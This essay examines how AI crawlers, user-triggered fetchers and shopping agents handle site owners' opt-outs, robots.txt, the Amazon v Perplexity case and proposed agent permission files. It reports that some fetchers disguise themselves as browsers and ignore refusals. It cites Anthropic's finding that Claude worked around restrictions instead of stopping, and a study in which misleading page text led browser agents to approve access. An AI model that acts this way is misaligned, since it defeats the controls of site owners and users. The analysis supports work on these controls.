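Shared tools could reduce the cost of filtering, which was the main obstacle for the team of three. Privacy signals offer some support for this. Many websites use ready-made software to show cookie banners and record choices, and one product, OneTrust, ran on 17.8 percent of the websites that Aziz and Wilson studied. When Aziz and Wilson opted out through such software, their refusal reached advertisers more often than when they used GPC. But webXray found that some of these tools often failed, one more than 90 percent of the time. A faulty tool repeats its error on every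 website that uses it, and an error in a shared filter would likewise affect every developer using it.

Companies can also set conditions for others that depend on them. When the advertising industry announced that it would stop accepting the first version of its consent signal, popular websites switched to the new version, but less popular ones were much slower to do so. A company or public authority buying an AI system could similarly require evidence that its developer had checked for opt-outs. This would influence developers who sell to these buyers, but not hobbyists who give their models away.

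Rules set by hosting platforms would reach smaller developers. theCUBE Research puts the number of public datasets on Hugging Face at one million, alongside the 2.96 million models. The platform could ask everyone who uploads a web dataset to keep the page addresses and say when they last checked for opt-outs. It could check the small share of repositories that receive nearly all downloads, and check the rest only after a complaint. The anonymous team needs somewhere to publish, so it would have a reason to filter out opted-out pages even though no regulator knows who its members are. It could still move to a less demanding host, and the rules wouldn't affect a team that keeps its model private.

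## AI assistants and agents that fetch pages for a user

Most large AI companies keep their training crawlers away from pages that robots.txt disallows, but they are less willing to follow robots.txt when fetching a page to answer a user's question. If someone asks ChatGPT about a river, ChatGPT-User may request a newspaper's article about it, even if the newspaper's robots.txt disallows ChatGPT-User. OpenAI reasons that the user started the visit. On this view, the program is more like the user's browser than a crawler, and browsers don't check robots.txt.

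### Who chose the page

An AI assistant that fetches a page for a user is like a browser, up to a point. The user could open an article, copy it into the chat and ask for a summary, and robots.txt would not apply. An assistant that fetches the article for the user takes the same single page, whereas Koster designed robots.txt for programs that work through a site on their own.

A browser shows the page to a person, while an assistant's fetcher passes it to other software. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* cites this difference as a reason to apply robots.txt to the fetcher.

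An assistant may also open pages the user never asked for. A user who pastes an article's address into the chat has chosen that page, but if the user asks why a river flooded, the assistant's software picks which newspapers to open, much as a search engine would. OpenAI's policy covers both cases, because ChatGPT-User may visit a page whenever a user asks a question.

### Company policies

OpenAI's documentation used to list ChatGPT-User among the programs that site owners could manage through robots.txt. On 9 December 2025 the company narrowed the list to GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, as PPC Land reported, and wrote that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User.

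The other companies' positions differ:

| Company | Program or product | Published position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | robots.txt rules may not apply |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | same as OpenAI |
| Google | Google-Agent and other user-triggered fetchers | they generally ignore robots.txt |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | it obeys robots.txt |
| xAI | Grok | documentation doesn't address the question |
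| Microsoft | Copilot | owners can refuse grounding in a page tag or HTTP header |

Software can read robots.txt before it requests a page, but it can read Microsoft's control, a page tag or header, only after requesting the page. The control can therefore limit what Copilot does with the page but can't prevent the visit.

Under OpenAI's split policy, the newspaper can lose visibility in ChatGPT without gaining control over fetches made for users. If the newspaper disallows both OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User, OpenAI honours the first rule and removes it from ChatGPT's search answers, but may ignore the second and still open the article when a user asks about it.

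### Twelve assistants and their private addresses

Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?* describes a simple test of 12 assistants. The testers put two pages for each assistant on a website they ran, one allowed by robots.txt and one disallowed. Nothing linked to the pages and nobody could guess their addresses, so any request for a page had to come from the assistant that had received its address, whatever name the request carried. The testers pasted each address into the chat and asked for a summary and a secret reference number printed on the page.

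ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not fetch the disallowed page. The other nine assistants did: Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Mistral, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen, ERNIE and Kimi. Of those nine, only Mistral used an honest, recognisable name throughout. Copilot's request came through a scraping company, Diffbot, and looked like Chrome on a Linux computer. Grok's requests came from 17 network addresses in France, Mexico, Brazil and other countries, all falsely identified as browsers on a Mac. Some publishers disallow "Grok" in robots.txt, but Grok's fetcher didn't use that name in this test.

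The nine failures are strong evidence, because an assistant can't report a secret number from a page that was never fetched for it. The three successes are weaker evidence, because the testers ran one round on one site and an assistant might skip a page once for some other reason.

The findings of *Fetch, Read, Reuse* are also hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's success. Between September and November 2026, the researchers put test pages on two of their own sites and questioned models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI through the companies' APIs. Claude-User had requested robots.txt in the hour before 99.9 percent of its page requests. The researchers saw no robots.txt requests from ChatGPT-User and none they could attribute to xAI. Both sites allowed all crawlers, so the study did not test how fetchers respond to a refusal.

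Both results could still be correct. The ChatGPT app may behave differently from the developer interface, or OpenAI may check a copy of robots.txt that another of its crawlers collected. A larger test of both the app and the developer interface, using robots.txt files that refuse access, would settle the question.

### What TollBit's 15 percent measures

TollBit has data from many more websites. In its data, about 15 percent of identified AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed addresses in the first half of 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. TollBit sells access tools, so it is worth checking carefully how this figure is defined.

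PPC Land explains that TollBit counts any request to a disallowed address as a bypass, regardless of the operator's policy. A visit from ChatGPT-User therefore counts even though OpenAI no longer promises to obey such restrictions. The 15 percent figure measures how often fetchers override site owners' wishes, not how often companies break their promises. It covers only fetchers that TollBit could identify, so it probably misses programs that pose as browsers, as Grok's does. It is also a share of fetchers, which could mean programs or their visits, and not a share of websites that had a refusal overridden.

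TollBit's figures for individual fetchers are more useful to the newspaper. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each opened disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them in robots.txt. On many of the other sites, users may not have asked for a disallowed page, so the figures don't show that the fetchers obeyed robots.txt there.

Few European site owners have written rules for the newer fetchers. Only 9 percent of European sites disallow Claude-User, compared with 26 percent of North American sites, although Claude-User is the fetcher most likely to obey such rules. For Perplexity-User, the figures are 13 percent in Europe and 26 percent in North America.

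### How a live fetch differs from training

An opt-out added after a model is trained can't undo the training, but a fetcher that reads robots.txt before opening a page can follow a rule the owner wrote that morning. Anthropic's fetcher reads the file no more than a second before its first page request, so the check needn't keep users waiting.

The newspaper's potential loss is also more direct, because a person who gets the answer in a chat may not visit the site. In the developer-interface tests, the researchers saw no sign that any of the three companies' fetchers ran a page's scripts. Many websites load their ads with scripts, so a fetch may use the newspaper's server without showing anyone an ad. On Cloudflare's network, fetches triggered by users' questions grew more than 15-fold during 2025.

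Companies often reuse a page fetched for one person to answer others, although they defend live fetching by saying that the page is opened for one person. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all answered one customer's question from a page they had fetched for another. OpenAI kept its copies for about half an hour, while Anthropic and xAI could give outdated answers for a day or more. If a newspaper corrects a false claim in an article, some users may still receive the false version the next day.

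Reuse lowers the load on the newspaper's server but also lowers any income from charging for fetches. Suppose 1,000 people ask ChatGPT about the article in one day, and the newspaper charges one cent per fetch. If every question caused a fetch, the newspaper would earn $10. If OpenAI fetched the article only once every half hour, 48 fetches would serve all 1,000 people and the newspaper would earn 48 cents.

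The newspaper also can't always tell that an AI system has visited. Its server sees something different depending on which product the reader uses:

| The reader uses | The request comes from | The server log shows |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's fetcher | usually one visit from ChatGPT-User |
| Grok | addresses on many different networks | typically six visits that look like a Mac browser |
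| the Assistant in Comet, Perplexity's browser | the reader's own computer | what looks like an ordinary visit by the reader |

The newspaper could block ChatGPT-User with a firewall. Blocking Grok is harder because most of its requests don't come from data centres. The researchers traced only 38 of a random sample of 100 requests to hosting providers. With Comet, the reader's own browser opens the page and the AI works on what is already on the screen. If Comet sends no distinguishing signal, the newspaper can't block it without risking blocking the reader too.

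### Amazon v Perplexity

The first American appeals court decision on AI agents and computer-fraud law concerns Comet, Perplexity's browser. Comet's Assistant can shop on Amazon for a customer who has logged in. It sends screenshots of the browser window to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that it had disguised Comet as a human customer to get past technical barriers. According to Mondaq, Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling.

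Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar Californian law. Under the federal law, it had to show that Perplexity:

- intentionally accessed a computer,
- did so without authorisation or beyond what it was authorised to do,
- thereby obtained information from a protected computer, and
- caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), its rule is that a platform may revoke another company's access even if users willingly shared their passwords with that company. On 9 March 2026 a district judge relied on *Power Ventures* and ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts.

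The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon answered that an agent does far more than display pages, and that Perplexity itself had likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper. Without choosing between these comparisons, the judges held that the Assistant is a tool and that it is the customer who accesses the store. Receiving screenshots and returning instructions did not amount to entering Amazon's servers.

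*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the two computer-fraud laws could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for using an agent. They limited their ruling to "access" under those laws and to the facts before them. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

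The ruling depends on which computer requests the page. As the court understood it, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. ChatGPT-User fetches pages for OpenAI without using the reader's browser, so OpenAI may not be able to make the same argument. This difference may matter little for a public newspaper article, because the *hiQ* decision already made computer-fraud law a weak tool against visitors to public pages, but it matters more for pages behind a login.

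Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Contract law suits Amazon because its customers have agreed to its terms. It would help the newspaper against subscribers' agents, but less against those of casual readers, who have never agreed to any terms.

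Amazon has also kept using technical barriers. In September it blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords and that anything a user shares goes into secure storage.

### Users' tools and owners' terms

People have good reasons to choose their own software for reading web pages. An assistant can read an article aloud to someone with poor eyesight or translate it for someone who doesn't know the language. A broad right to refuse any software between the reader and the page could also affect screen readers and ad blockers. A shop that decides which assistants its customers may use can also keep out those that compare its prices with a rival's. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)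 reports that the appeals court thought blocking Comet would leave shoppers with less choice and hold back a new technology for no good reason.

Site owners have reasons to object to fetchers, since they pay for the servers and many depend on advertising for income, which fetchers may never display. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, comments alongside McCarthy that Amazon stated its wishes clearly and asks why the law shouldn't support them. But he expects owners to claim more control than they need, and warns that people could face legal trouble for failing to check each site's terms before visiting.

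The user's claim seems strongest when the software opens a page the user chose, shows the result to that user and discards the copy. It weakens when the company's software chooses the pages, and weakens further when the company keeps them to answer other people. An assistant could reasonably open a link that a user pasted but obey robots.txt when it chooses the pages itself. This would preserve most of the benefit to users and give the newspaper a say over the use that most resembles search.

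Such a rule would be practical for companies that run their own fetchers, as Anthropic's example suggests. It would have less effect on the many small developers whose fetchers never check robots.txt, or on agents inside a reader's browser. The newspaper could put the river article behind a login to block strangers' software, but a subscriber's agent would still get in through the subscriber's account.

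## Consent rules for agents that act on websites

An agent that gets into the newspaper's site can do more there than read. Suppose the newspaper sells prints of its river photograph in an online shop, and a reader asks an agent to buy one for at most €40 and have it sent to an aunt. The agent may have to log in, fill in a form and pay, which crawlers normally don't do. Each of these acts concerns several people:

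| Act | The site decides | The user decides | Others affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| log in | whether software may use a customer's account | whether to hand over a password or a more limited permission | people whose messages or details the account shows |
| post | whether it accepts automated posts | what appears under the user's name | the people discussed and other readers |
| buy | whether it sells to agents | the item, price and means of payment | a recipient, such as the aunt |
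| submit a form | whether it accepts automated entries | whether the answers are correct | anyone the answers name |

American law hasn't settled whether an agent needs permission from both the site and the user. In the Comet case, the district court found that customers' permission was probably not enough without Amazon's, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The appeals court's ruling on "access" left that question open.

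The aunt has the least say. She can't publish a signal on the newspaper's site, and she may not know that the reader has given her address to an AI company. At most, the site can protect her by restricting agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) lists third-party privacy as one of the legitimate reasons for doing so.

### terms.txt, from published terms to receipt

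In September 2026 Rajarshi Chowdhury, an independent researcher, proposed *terms.txt*, a file of access terms combined with a procedure that lets a site's own server enforce them. In simplified form, the newspaper's file might look like this:

```
Terms-Id: 2026-12-01

Path: /news/
Unsigned: allow
Purpose: agent     allow   use=reference
Purpose: train-ai  charge 0.002 USD/request

Path: /subscribers/
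Unsigned: challenge
Purpose: agent     charge 0.01 USD/request   delegation=read:subscribers
Purpose: train-ai  deny
```

In the news section, agents may refer to articles but not reproduce them in full, and training crawlers pay a fifth of a cent per page. In the subscribers' section, an agent has to sign its request, prove that a subscriber authorised it and pay one cent. If a subscriber asks an agent to summarise an article there, the exchange could go as follows:

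1. The agent's software fetches terms.txt and finds the rule for that section.
2. It gets a delegation token from the service that manages the subscriber's login. The token records that a subscriber, identified only by a pseudonym, lets this company's agent read these pages until a certain time.
3. It requests the article and states its purpose. The company's signature, based on Web Bot Auth, covers the purpose and the token, and is valid for at most five minutes.
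4. The newspaper's server checks the signature, token and terms. It finds no payment, so it replies with code 402 and the price.
5. The agent gets a voucher from a payment service and sends a new signed request with the voucher attached.
6. The server sends the article with a signed receipt that records the company, purpose, version of the terms, page and time. It also adds the receipt to a log designed to reveal later changes.

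The agent sends a signed request instead of clicking "I agree", but the signature doesn't cover the version of the terms. Only the newspaper's receipt records the version, so the company could still argue that it had read an older one.

The procedure also works only if agents sign their requests. A training crawler that leaves out its signature can read the news section free, because the newspaper admits unsigned visitors there. The newspaper can't easily require signatures everywhere, since readers' browsers don't sign their requests either. Chowdhury concedes that the protocol can't stop such scraping, but expects companies to sign because only signed requests give them access to paid content, subscribers' pages and receipts. A signature also can't prove that the stated purpose is true. After delivering an article, a site can look for signs of misuse and withdraw access, but only a contract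 governs whether the company trains on the article.

In tests on a single processor, the identity and payment checks added between 0.20 and 0.65 milliseconds to each request. At that speed, a million signed search requests would take about seven minutes. Chowdhury's test program also tries three ways around the rules that had worked on an earlier version. The tests involved no real internet traffic, so they show that the protocol adds little processing time but not that AI companies would use it. Chowdhury proposes counting the idea as a failure if sites publish terms and issue receipts for a year and companies behave as before.

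terms.txt covers fetching pages, and has no term for buying or posting. It could admit the reader's agent to the shop's pages without settling whether the agent may place an order.

### Rules for buttons and forms

Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a file for such acts, called agent-permissions.json. With this rule, the newspaper would let agents press the shop's buy button only after a person confirms:

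```
{
  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": "#buy",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
}
```

The software that controls the agent's browser checks the rule before each click, so it can stop the model from pressing a forbidden button. The file can also hold instructions in ordinary language, such as a ban on messaging other users. The model has to interpret these instructions and may get them wrong. A hostile site could also use them to manipulate agents, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat them as untrusted text.

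Two drafts by Cardillo set different defaults for uses a site owner hasn't addressed. Under ai.txt, which covers the use of content, training is refused unless the owner allows it, while scraping, indexing and caching are allowed unless the owner refuses. *AGENTS.TXT* (Cardillo, 2026) proposes a companion file that lists what agents can do on a site, such as searching its products, and where to send each request. If the file contains no other access rules, agents may use only the listed functions. Both files are advisory, and servers still have to enforce their own limits.

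An earlier draft with the same name, Dutta's *AGENTS.TXT* (2025), treated a faulty file as a complete refusal, whereas a faulty robots.txt may restrict nobody. Dutta's draft has lapsed, but A2WF, a framework for website operators, offers another file that lists permitted actions, siteai.json. Shops may therefore face as many competing formats as publishers do.

### Buying one print

Suppose the newspaper's shop has several of these files. Its robots.txt lets the agent crawl the shop. Its agents.txt lists a product search but no way to order, so agents aren't allowed to order. The agent-permissions.json file lets agents use the buy button if a person confirms. The shop's terms of use, which the reader accepted when opening an account, forbid automated purchases.

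There is no common rule for which of these takes precedence, and Cardillo's ai.txt draft leaves conflicts between signals to future standards. For content, treating any refusal as final could cancel permissions that the owner meant to give. For a purchase, that rule does much less harm, because the agent can still find the print, fill the basket and leave the last click to the reader. The reader's agreement to the price would not entitle the agent to make that click, because the reader can't consent for the shop.

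Most shops will probably have none of these files. If agents treated a missing file as refusal, they could buy almost nothing. A shop with a public buy button is inviting orders, so a missing file is reasonable evidence that it will accept one ordinary purchase. It is much weaker evidence that a ticket seller will accept an order for 500 seats, or that a support group wants automated posts.

If the agent orders the wrong size, the user probably has to deal with the consequences. *Anumati* (2026) cites the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for US states, under which a contract made by an electronic agent binds the person using the agent, even if that person is unaware of the contract. It also warns that agents may keep working under terms that a site has since changed, which adds to the user's legal risk.

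The AI company may still be liable for some of what its agent does. The appeals court in the Perplexity case did not decide whether tort claims against the company could succeed. Goldman, commenting alongside McCarthy, recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG passed their requests through many network addresses to avoid blocking. The more a company does to carry out a purchase, the more likely a court may be to hold it responsible, but nobody yet knows how much involvement is enough.

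### What carries over from crawling

Defaults matter for agents as they do for crawlers. *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Amazon blocks Meta's Muse, while Walmart announced in October that it would admit outside agents. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reports that Shopify welcomed Muse. Shopify hosts other merchants' shops, so its choice may decide the policy on agents for shopkeepers who have never thought about them, much as Shoptet's default decided the policy on AI training.

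A shop can use agents.txt to set separate rules for an agent called "claude", but an agent that presents itself as an ordinary browser won't match that name. robots.txt has the same gap. Both files are also voluntary, so they affect only developers who choose to check them.

The newspaper has more control over a purchase than over copying, because its server can refuse an order, limit its size or cancel it later, but the newspaper can't recall a copied article. Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026) reports that American Express has told customers that agents signing in with their credentials may no longer be able to connect.

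Accounts also make it less important to know who built the agent. Walmart plans to give each outside agent its own profile within the customer's account, with a spending limit that the customer sets. If the limit is $50, a faulty agent can lose the customer at most $50 there, whether it was built by Meta or a small unknown developer. Walmart can also trace a strange order to a customer and ask about it. Public forms and comment sections that require no account lack these safeguards.

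People usually notice harm from an agent's action sooner and more easily than harm from AI training. A wrong charge appears on the next bank statement, whereas unwanted training often goes unnoticed. A refund can correct the charge, but not every mistake can be undone. If an agent posts a false accusation, people may read it before anyone can delete it.

### When an agent meets a refusal

Clear permissions are of little use unless the agent stops at their limits. In most of the cases that Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

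Telling an agent not to approve access that the user's task never mentioned may not be enough to stop it. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested whether misleading text on a page could lead browser agents to approve such access. The rule often failed when the researchers only stated it to the model, but held every time when they enforced it at the web service.

### Competing remedies

Pattison and colleagues want agents to identify themselves, and websites to disclose how they treat agents. Where a person could visit a site anonymously, an agent would only have to show that someone had authorised it. But agents that identify themselves honestly, like crawlers that do the same, are easier to block. Williams-Sonoma has banned outside shopping agents and admits only its own, Olive, according to KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* (2026). The ban gives people who want to shop there with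 other agents a reason to disguise them.

Pattison and colleagues therefore combine identification with a strong presumption that people may use an agent wherever they may go themselves. A site could restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, such as fraud or an overloaded server, and only by the least restrictive means. Protecting its own shopping assistant from competition wouldn't justify a restriction. They say losing advertising income may not either, since people may already use ad blockers. That would be hard on the newspaper. They answer that publishers can sell licences and charge agents small fees, but this is less convincing for a small publisher with little bargaining power. Platforms have also told them that an agent answering one question may cause 20 times as much traffic as a person. One of the researchers works at Imbue, an AI company.

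Another approach is to hold whoever deploys the agent liable. This suits large companies, which can test their agents and pay for damage. It works less well against an anonymous team with no money, and the threat of lawsuits may drive out careful small developers first. Making users liable for everything seems unfair, because they can't inspect the software. Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, suggests a fairer division. A user who asked an agent to order something from a shop would be liable for the order, and the company would be liable for anything its agent did beyond that, such as collecting the shop's pages as training data.

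Developers could also build permission checks into the tools that control agents' browsers. Many agents rely on a few such tools, so Marro and colleagues expect most developers to leave the checks on once they are the default. Someone who runs their own agent could still remove them. The checks can also miss an action, for example if a shop renames its buy button without updating the rule.

The strictest remedy is for agents to refuse high-stakes acts unless the site allows them and the user confirms each one. Suppose an agent gets one payment in 1,000 wrong and the user loses the whole sum. Ten seconds of checking costs 5 cents for a user who values an hour at €18. That is slightly more than the average loss of 4 cents on the €40 print, but far less than the average loss of €20 on a €20,000 transfer. The amount of money involved is an incomplete guide, though, because a false statement on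 an official form can do serious harm even when the form is free to submit. People may also start approving requests without reading them if agents ask too often, which is a reason to keep the list of high-stakes acts short. A bank can apply the rule without relying on the agent by requiring a code from the customer's phone before any large transfer.
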